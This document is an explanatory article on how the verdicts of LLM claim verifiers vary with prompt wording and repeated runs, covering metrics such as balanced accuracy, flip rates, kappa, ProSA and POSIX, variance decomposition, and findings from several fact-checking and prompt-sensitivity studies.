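# Prompt sensitivity in LLM claim verifiers, and whether question-based prompting makes their verdicts more stable

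## What a claim verifier does and why its verdict can change

A claim verifier is a large language model (LLM), the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, that reads a claim and returns a verdict, most often "supported" or "not supported". In an automated fact-checking system, other stages pick out the statements worth checking, search for evidence and write an explanation. In *Generative Large Language Models in Automated Fact-Checking*, Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues (2024) reviewed 199 papers on LLMs in such systems and found that verification, together with the detection of fake news, was the most widely studied task. Developers also run verifiers on the output of other LLMs, to catch summaries that misreport an article or chatbot answers that go beyond their sources.

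Verifying a claim can take a lot of reading, as an example in *MiniCheck* (Tang, Laban and Durrett, 2024) shows. An LLM had summarized an interview in one sentence, which stated that some airlines say weather and labor problems are outside their control, but experts disagree. The verifier receives the transcript and the sentence inside a prompt template, the fixed instructions into which each claim and its evidence are inserted. Under a typical template, printed in *If We May De-Presuppose* (Roy Dipta and Ferraro, 2025), the verifier must decide whether the document supports the claim and reply with only one label. The template defines support to mean that the document bears out all the information in the claim.

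The summary sentence makes four claims: airlines blame the weather, airlines blame labor problems, experts reject the weather excuse, and experts reject the labor excuse. In the transcript, one speaker predicts that airlines will use both excuses, which supports the first two claims. The other speaker, Trippler, replies, "Weather, I understand. Labor: Come on, airlines, let's get it together." He rejects the labor excuse but accepts the weather excuse, so the third claim is unsupported and the right verdict on the whole sentence is "not supported". The verdict is easy to get wrong because Trippler says "I believe those are in their control" just before he accepts the weather excuse, and a verifier that gives that line more weight than the next one could well return "supported".

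Tang and colleagues define the verifier as a function $M(D, c)$ that takes a document $D$ and a claim $c$ and returns 1 for supported or 0 for unsupported. If there are several documents, only one has to support the claim for it to count as supported. A 0 can mean either that the evidence contradicts the claim or that it doesn't address it.

The "not supported" label also covers claims that are partly right, and these can be most of the unsupported ones. In *WiCE*, Kamoi, Goyal and colleagues (2023) paired Wikipedia sentences with the web pages they cite and had annotators judge each sentence in parts, three on average. A sentence is supported if every part has support, not supported if no part does, and partially supported otherwise. In the development set, 33% of the sentences were supported, 55% partially supported and 12% not supported. (These shares don't represent Wikipedia as a whole,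 because Kamoi and colleagues first filtered out sentences that a weaker model could easily confirm.) Researchers who need two labels usually count "partially supported" as "not supported", so about four in five of the unsupported claims are partly backed by the source. The annotators' agreement score was 0.62, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Many claims are probably close to the line between labels, where a small change in the prompt could change the verdict.

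### Evidence, memory and search

Whether a document supports a claim is a separate question from whether the claim is true. Experts may reject the weather excuse even though the transcript doesn't show that they do. A verifier with no evidence in its prompt can only judge whether the claim is true, and it has to rely on what the model learned in training.

*Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness* (Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues, 2025) tested five openly available models on the same claims, both from memory and with evidence supplied. On FEVEROUS, a set of claims about Wikipedia content, the small model Qwen2.5-7B was right 62% of the time from memory and 82% of the time with the correct evidence. On HOVER, where the evidence for a claim is spread over several articles, the larger Qwen3-32B improved only from 64% to 65%. Supplying evidence helps, but a verifier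 may still fail to combine evidence from different articles.

When a verifier searches the web for its own evidence, changes in its verdicts are harder to interpret, because a new verdict may be the correct response to different search results. Experiments on stability are easiest to interpret when researchers supply the evidence and keep it fixed. Even with evidence in the prompt, a model's memory can interfere. Vykopal and colleagues describe cases in which LLMs rely on outdated facts from training rather than the newer facts they were given.

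### Scoring a verifier

Accuracy, the share of verdicts that are correct, is misleading when most claims belong to one class. One of the test sets that Tang and colleagues built from summaries of news articles has 558 claims, of which about 10% are unsupported (roughly 502 supported and 56 unsupported). The table compares two invented verifiers on a set with the same split.

| Verifier | Supported claims it gets right (of 502) | Unsupported claims it gets right (of 56) | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
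|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers "supported" | 502 (100%) | 0 (0%) | 90% | 50% |
| Checks each claim, with some errors | 402 (80%) | 45 (80%) | 80% | 80% |

The useless verifier has the better accuracy. The percentages in brackets are recall on each class, the share of the claims truly belonging to a class that the verifier puts there. Balanced accuracy is the average of the two recalls:

$$\text{BAcc} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{TP}{TP+FN} + \frac{TN}{TN+FP}\right)$$

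Here $TP$ and $FN$ count the right and wrong verdicts on supported claims, and $TN$ and $FP$ count the right and wrong verdicts on unsupported claims. A verifier that always gives the same answer scores 50%, whatever the proportion of supported claims. This helps when comparing results across datasets, because that proportion varies widely. In another test set from the same collection, 77% of claims are unsupported, so the accuracy of always answering "supported" would fall from 90% to 23%.

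Balanced accuracy averages recall on supported and unsupported claims, so it hides the direction of the errors. Roy Dipta and Ferraro ran o4-mini, a reasoning model from OpenAI, on 300 biomedical claims, half of them supported, under several prompt templates. With the template they adapted from *MiniCheck*, recall was 74% on supported claims and 75% on unsupported ones. With one they wrote themselves, it was 87% and 50%. Balanced accuracy fell by only six points, from 74% to 68%, but the share of unsupported claims that the verifier let through doubled from 25% to 50%, a much larger change for someone using it to catch errors.

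### What can change between two verdicts

The instructions are the most obvious thing to vary. A developer can rephrase them, reorder their sections, add worked examples or ask for a different output format. Doing this without changing the task is hard. Roy Dipta and Ferraro describe two of their templates as basically the same text with the sections reorganized, but the printed versions also differ in content. One defines the two labels, while the other tells the model to judge only by the evidence but to use its "best judgement and previous knowledge" where information is missing, which allows it to rely on memory. If verdicts differ between those templates, some of the difference may be a reasonable response to different instructions.

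The claim can also be reworded without changing its meaning. The evidence can change too, and its position alone can affect accuracy. Bernardelle and colleagues placed the evidence at eleven different depths in filler text from Wikipedia's article on llamas, and varied the total length from about 2,000 to 16,000 tokens (a token is a word or a fragment of one). On FEVEROUS, Qwen2.5-7B reached 75% accuracy with the evidence at the start and 76% with it at the end, each at its best length. With the evidence in the middle, its accuracy ranged from 52% to 63%, and the lowest figure was below the 62% it scored with no evidence at all. Qwen3-32B was much steadier, so the weakness depends on the model. The model can also change, either because the user switches to another or because the provider updates it.

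All these changes alter the input or the program. The remaining source of variation, random sampling, operates even when both stay the same.

### How a model picks its next word

An LLM writes one token at a time. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, which may hold 100,000 or more, turns the scores into probabilities and draws one token at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favors the high scorers. If token $i$ has score $z_i$ and the temperature is $T$, its probability is

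$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Suppose the model is choosing between two labels, and "supported" scores 2 while "not supported" scores 1. At a temperature of 1, the model outputs "supported" with probability 0.73, so about one request in four returns the opposite verdict. The probability rises to 0.88 at a temperature of 0.5 and falls to 0.62 at 2. At a temperature of 0, the model by convention always takes the top-scoring token. When a verifier writes out its reasoning before the label, chance can affect the verdict at more points, since each sampled token becomes part of the text from which the model computes the next scores.

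Rewording the prompt can still change the verdict at temperature zero. In a closer case, where "supported" scores 1.1 and "not supported" scores 1.0, the verifier returns "supported" every time. If a reworded template lowers the score for "supported" by 0.2, the verifier returns "not supported" every time. Either template would look perfectly reliable to someone who only repeats the request.

A seed is a number that fixes the sequence of random draws, so a repeated request should produce the same text. Cohere, an AI company, tells customers that consecutive requests with the same seed will generate the same tokens, but that updates to the model may invalidate the seed. OpenAI promises only a "best effort", and returns a code, the system fingerprint, that changes when the company alters the configuration behind the model. Microsoft warns that some variation is still not uncommon when both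 the seed and the fingerprint match. The input also has to be identical, because a single extra space or line break can change the output, according to OpenAI's developer help page *Why am I getting different completions on Playground vs. the API?*

Researchers have handled this in different ways. Tang and colleagues set the temperature to zero for the LLMs they tested, while Roy Dipta and Ferraro kept the default settings and averaged two or three runs. Some newer models don't let users choose the temperature. OpenRouter's *Claude 4.7 Migration Guide* notes that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 ignores the temperature setting, and users in *GPT-5 models*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, quote an error message stating that only the default temperature of 1 is allowed. Anyone who builds a verifier on such a model has to repeat requests to find out how much its verdicts vary.

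### Two forms of question-based prompting

Question-based prompting turns the claim into questions that the model considers or answers before it gives a verdict. For the airline sentence, the questions might be whether airlines blame the weather, whether they blame labor problems, whether experts reject the weather excuse, and whether experts reject the labor excuse.

The questions can serve purely as guidance, in which case they appear in the prompt beside the claim and the evidence, and the model still makes one overall judgment. Roy Dipta and Ferraro's main method works this way, with templates that suggest going through the questions but allow the model to ignore irrelevant ones. The verdict doesn't have to follow from the answers, and in some of the failures Roy Dipta and Ferraro examined, the model had overlooked parts of the questions.

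Alternatively, the model answers each question separately and a further step combines the answers. That step may be a fixed rule, such as the one Tang and colleagues tested with short statements in place of questions. The verifier judged each statement on its own, and the claim passed only if every statement did. For the airline sentence, the correct answers would be yes, yes, no and yes, so the claim would fail under this rule. TELLER, one of the systems in Vykopal and colleagues' survey, likewise reduces a claim to yes/no parts and combines their truth values. Or another LLM judgment may combine the answers. Roy Dipta and Ferraro tried a variant in which one step answers the questions and passes the answers to the final judge.

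Requiring every part of a claim to pass makes the link from answers to verdict explicit, but it also pushes verdicts toward "not supported". If each of four checks is right 95% of the time and the errors are independent, a fully supported claim passes all four only 81% of the time, while a claim with one unsupported part passes about 4% of the time. The rule therefore lowers recall on supported claims and raises it on unsupported ones.

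Either form can be expected to give steadier verdicts because the questions specify what to check, so less depends on how the template describes the job. But an LLM usually writes the questions, and it may write different ones on the next run, which adds a new source of variation. Questions can also carry false premises into the check. Roy Dipta and Ferraro try to solve this with a de-presupposition step, which rewrites questions so that they take no unchecked fact for granted.

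### Stability across wordings, stability across runs, and accuracy

A test of that expectation has to distinguish three outcomes. A verdict is stable across wordings if it stays the same when the template or phrasing changes but the task doesn't. It is stable across runs if it stays the same when the identical request is repeated. Accuracy, here mostly balanced accuracy, concerns whether the verdict is right. A method can improve any one of these without changing the others. A verifier that always answers "supported" is perfectly stable in both senses but useless. Two templates can also be equally accurate and still give different verdicts. If each is right on 80 claims out of 100 but they fail on different claims, they can disagree on as many as 40.

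Checking a claim once gives one sampled verdict from one prompt wording. An editor deciding whether to print a sentence can't tell from that verdict alone whether every reasonable prompt template and every repeat run would have produced it, or whether the verifier had a 0.73 probability of returning it.

Vykopal and colleagues treat this instability as one of the main open problems in the field. They write that small changes in wording, prompt structure or choice of examples can lead to substantially different predictions for the same claim. High temperatures, they add, produce inconsistent verdicts when the same query is repeated, which they consider untenable where the stakes are high. They partly blame evaluation practice, since a benchmark result from a single fixed prompt conceals the instability, and they want benchmarks to measure how much performance varies with the prompt. Because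 they give no figures, estimates of the problem's size have to come from individual experiments.

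## How variance across prompts and runs is measured

Stability experiments record a verdict on each claim for every prompt template or repeat run. Some measures calculate accuracy for each template or run and compare the scores. Others count how often the verdict on each claim changes. Accuracy scores can stay similar even when verdicts on individual claims change often.

### Comparing accuracy scores

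The simplest measure is the spread, which is the highest accuracy minus the lowest across a set of prompts. It gives developers a rough idea of how much the choice of template could matter, but it uses only two of the scores and tends to grow as researchers try more prompts. If template accuracies followed a normal distribution, the average spread would be 1.7 standard deviations for three templates and 3.3 for twelve. For the same verifier, a study with twelve templates would then report, on average, about twice the spread of a study with three.

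The standard deviation uses every score and doesn't grow in this way. For $P$ templates with accuracies $A_1, \dots, A_P$ and mean $\bar{A}$, it is

$$s = \sqrt{\frac{1}{P-1}\sum_{p=1}^{P}(A_p - \bar{A})^2}$$

Researchers who compare several models often ask instead whether the ranking of the models survives a change of prompt. Spearman's rank correlation is 1 if two prompts rank the models identically and −1 if they reverse the order. For $K$ models, where $d_k$ is the difference between model $k$'s two ranks,

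$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_k d_k^2}{K(K^2-1)}$$

This measure ignores the size of the gaps between models, and it is coarse when few models are compared. If two models with adjacent ranks swap places, the correlation falls to 0.8 with four models but only to 0.96 with seven. Adding a few models that are far better than the rest also raises the correlation, even though no model has become more stable.

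None of these measures registers changes that cancel out. The table breaks down the earlier example of two templates that are each right on 80 claims out of 100 but fail on different ones:

| | Template B right | Template B wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Template A right | 60 | 20 | 80 |
| Template A wrong | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

With only two labels, the verdicts differ whenever exactly one template is right, so here they differ on 40 claims. If both templates were wrong on the same 20 claims, they would never disagree, and if their errors were independent, they would disagree on about 32. The spread and standard deviation of accuracy are zero in all three cases.

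### Counting changed verdicts

The flip rate is the share of repeated answers to one item that differ from the most common answer. A verifier that returns "supported" with probability 0.73 has a long-run flip rate of 0.27, and with two labels the rate can't exceed 0.5. A few runs will understate the long-run rate. If a verifier returns each of two labels with probability 0.5, its average flip rate over three runs is 0.25, half the long-run rate, because each set of runs is compared with whichever label came up more often in that set.

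A stricter measure is the share of claims that get the same verdict in every run, which falls as the number of runs increases. A claim that gets its usual verdict 95% of the time has an 86% chance of getting it in all of three runs, but only a 54% chance in all of twelve. Shares from two studies are therefore comparable only if both used the same number of runs or prompts.

Agreement coefficients compare the columns in pairs and correct for the agreement that chance alone would produce. If $p_o$ is the share of claims on which two columns agree, and $p_e$ is the share expected if each assigned its labels at random in its usual proportions, Cohen's kappa is

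$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Suppose each of the two templates in the example returns "supported" for half the claims. Chance agreement would then be 50%, so their 60% agreement gives a kappa of only 0.2. Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha both extend the idea to more than two columns. Alpha also works when some verdicts are missing, according to *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on AI measurement from Stanford AIMS Lab. Alpha is $1 - D_o/D_e$, where $D_o$ is the observed disagreement and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance.

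The correction for chance makes these coefficients sensitive to the mix of labels. If two runs agree on 90% of claims and each returns "supported" half the time, kappa is 0.80. If each returns "supported" 90% of the time, chance agreement is 82% and kappa drops to 0.44, although the number of changed verdicts is the same. If a verifier always answers "supported", kappa is undefined because the formula divides zero by zero. Researchers should report the raw disagreement alongside the coefficient.

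Alpha can measure stability across runs and across wordings. Barrie, Palaiologou and Törnberg (2024), in *Prompt Stability Scoring for Text Annotation with Large Language Models*, ran one prompt 30 times on up to 500 texts and treated each run as a separate human rater. To measure stability across wordings, they had a separate model paraphrase the prompt and treated each paraphrase as a rater. They recommend checking stability before measuring accuracy, not instead of it.

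### ProSA and POSIX

Researchers were calling for tests with more than one prompt before most of these tools existed. *POSIX* (Chatterjee, Renduchintala and colleagues, 2024) credits Sclar and colleagues with introducing the spread as a measure of prompt sensitivity in 2023. It also lists three papers from 2023 and 2024 that urged benchmark designers to include several versions of each prompt. *Best Practices for Text Annotation with Large Language Models* (2024) recommended running several paraphrases of the prompt on part of the data and using Krippendorff's alpha to compare the results.

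Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProSA*, objected that most studies compared only average scores and so missed changes on individual questions. Their measure, PromptSensiScore, takes every pair of prompts for a question and records how much the results differ. For question $i$ and $P$ prompts,

$$S_i = \frac{\sum_{p<q} |Y_i(p) - Y_i(q)|}{P(P-1)/2}$$

where $Y_i(p)$ is 1 if the answer under prompt $p$ is right and 0 if it is wrong. The score for a dataset is the average of $S_i$. Twelve prompts form 66 pairs. If one prompt gives a wrong answer and eleven give right ones, 11 pairs differ and the score is 0.17. With three wrong answers, 27 pairs differ and the score is 0.41. Zhuo and colleagues call a model robust if its average is below 0.1. For a verifier with two labels, the score is simply the share of prompt pairs that return different verdicts, the same quantity as $D_o$ in Krippendorff's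 alpha.

Zhuo and colleagues tested eight openly available models with 12 hand-written prompts on four datasets, and also tested two commercial models on programming problems. On those problems, GPT-4o averaged 80% accuracy with a sensitivity of 0.15, while Llama-3-70B averaged 71% with a sensitivity of 0.07. Llama tended to fail the hard problems under every prompt, whereas GPT-4o solved some of them under some prompts, so a low sensitivity score can come from consistent failure. In a separate test with multiple-choice questions, models were more sensitive to the prompt when they gave their chosen answer a lower probability. Verifiers should likewise be more sensitive on claims near the line between "supported" and "not supported".

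POSIX uses the model's probabilities directly. If $y_j$ is the response to prompt $x_j$ and $L_j$ is its length in tokens, the sensitivity over $N$ versions of a prompt is

$$\psi = \frac{1}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i \neq j}\frac{\left|\log P(y_j \mid x_i) - \log P(y_j \mid x_j)\right|}{L_j}$$

Each term measures how much the probability of a response changes when another version of the prompt replaces the one that produced it. Chatterjee and colleagues wanted an index that rises when the model gives more distinct responses, when its answers are spread more evenly among them, when the responses differ more in meaning, and when its confidence changes more while the response stays the same. An accuracy score doesn't capture these changes in confidence, and it can't distinguish a model that repeats one wrong answer from one that gives a new wrong answer each time.

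For a verifier, though, this sensitivity to confidence can be misleading. In the earlier example, a small rewording moves the probability of "supported" from 0.525 to 0.475. At temperature zero the verdict flips every time, yet $\psi$ is only 0.10 (treating each label as one token). If two other templates give "supported" probabilities of 0.95 and 0.55, the verdict never changes, but $\psi$ is 0.55. POSIX also takes a lot of computation, because the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of prompts, and it requires token probabilities that some commercial providers don't supply.

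Chatterjee and colleagues found that adding one worked example to the prompt usually lowered the index a lot. For Llama-2-7B on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions, the index fell from 1.12 to 0.51 when the prompts differed in template and from 0.16 to 0.035 when they were paraphrases. Larger models and models trained to follow instructions weren't reliably less sensitive.

### Separating claims, prompts and runs

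A verdict can be wrong because the claim is hard, because the prompt is poor, because that prompt handles that claim badly, or because of an unlucky draw. A simple variance model gives each cause its own term. Let $Y_{cpr}$ be 1 if the verdict on claim $c$ under prompt $p$ in run $r$ is right, and 0 otherwise. Then

$$Y_{cpr} = \mu + C_c + P_p + (CP)_{cp} + R_{cpr}$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall accuracy. $C_c$ is the effect of the claim's difficulty, $P_p$ is the amount by which a prompt raises or lowers accuracy on all claims, $(CP)_{cp}$ is the extra effect of a prompt on a particular claim, and $R_{cpr}$ is the variation between identical requests. If the effects are independent, their variances add up:

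$$\text{Var}(Y) = \sigma^2_C + \sigma^2_P + \sigma^2_{CP} + \sigma^2_R$$

In the example of two templates with 80% accuracy and 40 disagreements, the prompt effect is zero. All the disagreement comes from the claim-by-prompt interaction and variation between runs, and a single run of each template can't show how much comes from each source. One wrong verdict might mean that the template always fails on the claim, or that it fails one time in ten. Stanford AIMS Lab makes the same point about any test scored as right or wrong, where only repeated trials of the same combination can separate an interaction from chance.

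| Design | What it identifies | What it can't separate |
|---|---|---|
| One prompt, one run | Overall accuracy with that prompt | All four sources of variance |
| One prompt, repeated runs | Run-to-run variance for that prompt | Claim difficulty from the claim-by-prompt interaction; the prompt effect is invisible |
| Several prompts, one run each | Claim and prompt variance | The interaction from run-to-run variance |
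| Several prompts, repeated runs of each | All four | None of the four |

Comparing prompts requires testing them on the same claims. Repeating a single prompt has become a common way to show that an LLM is reliable, but *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on using LLMs as raters, warns that agreement between runs generalizes only to the prompt and model tested. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), a small test on 10 questions, two equivalent prompts produced different flip rates and, on several questions, different majority verdicts. The tutorial also treats a paraphrase that adds a criterion as a different measuring instrument, so differences in its results don't count as prompt variance. By that standard, a template that tells the verifier to use its own knowledge and one that restricts it to the evidence don't belong in the same set of prompts.

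*Brittlebench* uses the third design. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) split the variance in whether answers are correct into a part due to the question and a part due to everything that changes between answers to the same question. Because they ran each version once, the second part includes run-to-run variance, and they describe that part as an upper bound on the effect of the prompt.

How much each source matters also depends on what the researcher wants to know. Average the verdicts over $N$ claims, $P$ prompts and $R$ runs, and the variance of the resulting accuracy is

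$$\text{Var}(\bar{Y}) = \frac{\sigma^2_C}{N} + \frac{\sigma^2_P}{P} + \frac{\sigma^2_{CP}}{NP} + \frac{\sigma^2_R}{NPR}$$

Adding more claims shrinks every term except the prompt effect, which shrinks only with more prompts. A large test set with one template can therefore give a precise result for that template that is misleading about the task. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, demonstrated this with a statistical model that also includes the choice of LLM judge. The judges decided which of two chatbot answers was better. The 95% intervals computed from one judge and one prompt contained the average over all judges and prompts at a reasonable rate with 100 comparisons, but only 78% of the time with 2,000.

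Messing's safety experiment is closer to claim verification, because three LLM judges gave yes-or-no verdicts on whether 141 chatbot responses were safe. The choice of judge accounted for 43.8% of the variance in the average score, and prompt wording on its own for less than 0.5%. Wording can still matter, because a further 12.4% came from differences in how prompts affected each judge, and these percentages describe the average over all responses. Run-to-run noise nearly vanished from that average but was large for individual responses, so averaging over responses doesn't help someone checking a single claim.

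### Sampling error and paired comparisons

Even a perfectly stable verifier would get a somewhat different score on a different sample of claims. Each recall is a proportion, so with true recall $r$ and $n$ claims its variance is $r(1-r)/n$. The supported and unsupported claims are separate samples, so the variances of the two recalls add. Balanced accuracy is half the sum of the recalls, which divides the variance by four:

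$$\text{SE}(\text{BAcc}) = \frac{1}{2}\sqrt{\frac{r_1(1-r_1)}{n_1} + \frac{r_2(1-r_2)}{n_2}}$$

For example, a verifier with recalls of 87% and 54% on 150 claims per class has a balanced accuracy of 70.5%. The terms under the root are $0.1131/150$ and $0.2484/150$, so the standard error is about 2.5 percentage points and the 95% interval is roughly 66% to 75%. Halving the interval would take four times as many claims.

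The formula assumes that the claims are independent. Ten claims about the same document provide less information than ten claims about different documents, and *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives versions of the standard error that account for this clustering. Paraphrases of one question are not independent either, so *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) resamples whole questions together with all their paraphrases.

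It would also be wrong to compare two prompts by checking whether their intervals overlap. When both prompts judge the same claims, a hard claim tends to lower both scores, and the shared difficulty cancels out of the difference. Only claims on which exactly one prompt is right affect the comparison. If prompt A alone is right on $b$ claims and prompt B alone on $c$ claims, out of $n$, the standard error of the difference in accuracy is

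$$\text{SE}(A - B) = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

Suppose one prompt is right on 225 of 300 claims and another on 210, a difference of five percentage points. If the prompts judged separate samples of 300 claims, the standard error of the difference would be 3.6 points, and the difference could easily be chance. If they judged the same claims, the standard error depends on how often only one prompt is right. With 20 claims that only the first prompt gets right and 5 that only the second gets right, the standard error is 1.6 points, and the difference is about three times as large. If those counts were 60 and 45, the accuracies would be the same, but the standard error would be 3.4 points. Readers can't tell these two cases apart if a paper reports only the accuracies.

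*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) found that in paired comparisons of models, which match results question by question, run-to-run noise from randomly sampled answers is typically larger than the remaining noise from the choice of questions. Averaging several runs can then reduce noise more than adding questions.

Disagreements on individual claims also increase the standard deviation of scores across prompts. If a set of templates are equally accurate in the long run but any two disagree on 20% of claims, their scores on a set of 300 claims will still have a standard deviation of about 1.8 points. An observed standard deviation of two points is therefore weak evidence that some templates are better than others, even though switching templates changes many verdicts.

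Estimating a standard deviation takes more runs than estimating an average. The table shows the range in which the true standard deviation could lie, as a multiple of the estimate, if the scores are normally distributed.

| Number of runs | 95% interval for the true standard deviation |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.45 to 32 times the estimate |
| 3 | 0.52 to 6.3 times |
| 10 | 0.69 to 1.8 times |
| 30 | 0.80 to 1.3 times |

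When two methods are each run three times, one method's estimated standard deviation must be more than six times the other's for the difference to be significant at the usual 5% level. Two or three runs can improve the estimate of a verifier's accuracy, but they can hardly show that one method is more stable than another. The same limit applies to standard deviations calculated across three prompts.

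### When the scoring causes the variance

The measures so far assume that the researcher has read each answer correctly. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that much of the prompt sensitivity in earlier studies came from scoring programs that failed to recognize right answers. They tested seven models, four openly available and three commercial, on three multiple-choice benchmarks (ARC-Challenge, OpenbookQA and GPQA Diamond) and three with free-form answers (NarrativeQA, MATH and SimpleQA). Each question appeared in 12 templates that differed in instructions and answer format. The models always output the most probable token, which removes random sampling as a cause of differences.

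For the multiple-choice questions, the rigid method compared the probabilities the model gave to the answer options and ignored what it wrote. This can misjudge the model's choice when the template changes the expected form of the answer. Some of the 12 templates asked for a sentence such as "The answer is [choice]", and four numbered the options instead of lettering them. A model about to write "The answer is" may give every bare option a tiny probability, so the ranking of the options is a poor guide to its choice. In the alternative method, the model wrote an answer and another LLM, Gemini 2.0 Flash, compared it with the correct one.

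On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the accuracy of Google's Gemma-2 ranged from 25% to 90% under rigid scoring, with a standard deviation of 0.28. With a model as grader, the standard deviation was 0.005. (The paper gives the range under model grading as 0.17, which is impossible because twelve scores with that range have a standard deviation of at least 0.035. The intended figure was probably 0.017.) Model rankings also became more consistent on most benchmarks. The table gives the average rank correlation between templates for the same models under both scoring methods, and the results of a human check described below.

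| Benchmark | Rank correlation, rigid scoring | Rank correlation, model as grader | Questions with the same correctness under all 12 templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 | 86% |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 | 80% |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 | 52% |
| NarrativeQA | 0.59 | 0.87 | 66% |
| MATH | 0.96 | 0.96 | 68% |
| SimpleQA | not available | 0.81 | 88% |

A model grader isn't essential. On MATH, a rule-based scoring program that recognizes equivalent mathematical expressions gave results similar to a model grader's. The outcome also didn't depend on one particular grader or on testing recent models. GPT-4o-mini as the grader produced nearly the same scores on ARC-Challenge, and for the older Llama-2-7B, using a model grader cut the standard deviation from 0.14 to 0.02.

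A lenient grader could hide real differences between templates, so Hua and colleagues had three students mark one model's answers to 50 questions per benchmark, with each question asked under all 12 templates. The students mostly agreed with the grader. Fleiss' kappa for correctness across the templates was between 0.67 and 0.79, and the share of questions whose answers were all correct or all incorrect ranged from 52% to 88%. Hua and colleagues take these figures as further evidence that templates have little effect.

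### What carries over to two-label verdicts

Scoring errors are less likely when a verifier returns "supported" or "not supported", because a program can usually read the label directly from the response. A careless program can still mistake "not supported" for "supported" by searching only for the second word, or mark a response wrong because it ended before the label. Messing found the second problem on MMLU. With four prompts that asked for an answer letter, prompt-related terms made up 2.7% of the variance in average accuracy. A fifth prompt omitted that instruction, and many responses ended before giving an answer. Scoring those responses as wrong would have raised the prompt-related share to 70%.

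Vague instructions can have a similar effect. *Revisiting Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models for Text Classification* (Pecher, Spiegel and colleagues, 2026) compared minimal prompts with prompts that state the task and the permitted labels, using ten variants of each and models with 3 to 13 billion parameters. On multiple-choice questions, accuracy varied by 20 to 30 points across the minimal prompts but by only 2 to 3 points across the clear ones. On text classification, which included sorting film reviews into two labels, positive and negative, clear instructions often helped, but for some models they lowered accuracy or made it more variable. A template that states the task and its two labels should therefore avoid the large swings found in older studies, but it may not remove all sensitivity.

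*Flaw or Artifact?* had people read the answers, which gives a better idea of how much prompt sensitivity remains when rigid scoring can't be the cause. On ARC-Challenge, Gemma-2's accuracy had a standard deviation of half a point across templates, yet it answered 7 of the 50 questions correctly under some templates and incorrectly under others. On the much harder GPQA Diamond, correctness changed on 24 of 50 questions. For a verifier with two labels, a change in correctness is always a change of verdict, so similar behavior would mean that between 14% and 48% of claims get conflicting verdicts somewhere among 12 templates.

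That range is only a rough guide to claim verification. It comes from other tasks, each tested on 50 questions with one model, and a question counts as unstable if even one template deviates. For ARC-Challenge, a kappa of 0.77 and an accuracy of about 90% imply that two randomly chosen templates differ in correctness on only about 4% of questions. Switching templates once would therefore change few results, but about one question in seven would be in doubt for a user who needs every reasonable template to agree.

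*Brittlebench*, which tests newer models, points to more sensitivity than Hua and colleagues' conclusion suggests. Romanou and colleagues attribute about half of the variance in correctness to changes in the prompt for most openly available models, and more than a quarter for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. But many of their changes were typos, missing words or stray punctuation. Paraphrasing lowered Claude's multiple-choice accuracy by at most 0.4 points on average and GPT-5's by 5.7. Claude's drop can be small even though its variance share is large, because the share includes changes in correctness that cancel out in the average.

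A template can also make a verifier stricter, shifting many borderline claims from "supported" to "not supported" at once. Multiple-choice tests don't capture this kind of variation because the letters A to D have no meaning of their own. Balanced accuracy largely hides the shift because it averages the recalls of the two classes, so a stability test for verifiers also needs the standard deviation of each recall and the share of claims whose verdict changes.

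## Experiments that reword the instructions or the claim

More detailed instructions can more than double the share of false claims that a verifier labels "incorrect". Ghafoor, Manzoor and Hou (2026), in *Beyond Verdicts*, gave three models 84 false health claims, each of which cites a real study and misrepresents it. As evidence, the models received either the full study or selected passages. They could answer "correct", "incorrect" or "not enough information", and they judged every claim three times with a short prompt and three times with a detailed one. The table shows the results with the full study, in percent. (The verdict shares for Claude Opus 4.7 don't add up to 100 because some responses contained no verdict.)

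| Model | Prompt | "Correct" | "Incorrect" | "Not enough information" | Same verdict in all three runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Short | 20.6 | 32.5 | 46.8 | 71.4 |
| GPT-5 | Detailed | 15.9 | 74.6 | 9.5 | 72.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | Short | 30.6 | 39.7 | 29.8 | 81.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | Detailed | 23.8 | 73.4 | 2.8 | 85.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Short | 32.1 | 19.8 | 45.6 | 87.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Detailed | 38.6 | 44.6 | 15.7 | 100.0 |

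The share of claims labeled "incorrect" rose by 42 percentage points for GPT-5, 34 for Qwen3-32B and 25 for Opus 4.7. With 84 claims, the standard error of GPT-5's increase is at most about 10 points, so chance can't explain that increase.

Most of the increase came from claims that the models had labeled "not enough information", and much less came from claims they had accepted. GPT-5 accepted only 5 points fewer false claims under the detailed prompt, and Opus 4.7 accepted 6 points more. A verifier with two labels would count both "incorrect" and "not enough information" as "not supported". Scored that way, GPT-5 would have caught 79% of the false claims with the short prompt and 84% with the detailed one. Qwen3-32B would have gone from 69% to 76%, and Opus 4.7 would have dropped from 65% to 60%. With selected passages as evidence, GPT-5 would have stayed at 81%, but Opus 4.7 would have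 improved from 51% to 70%. The effect of the detailed prompt depends heavily on the set of labels, as well as on the model and the evidence.

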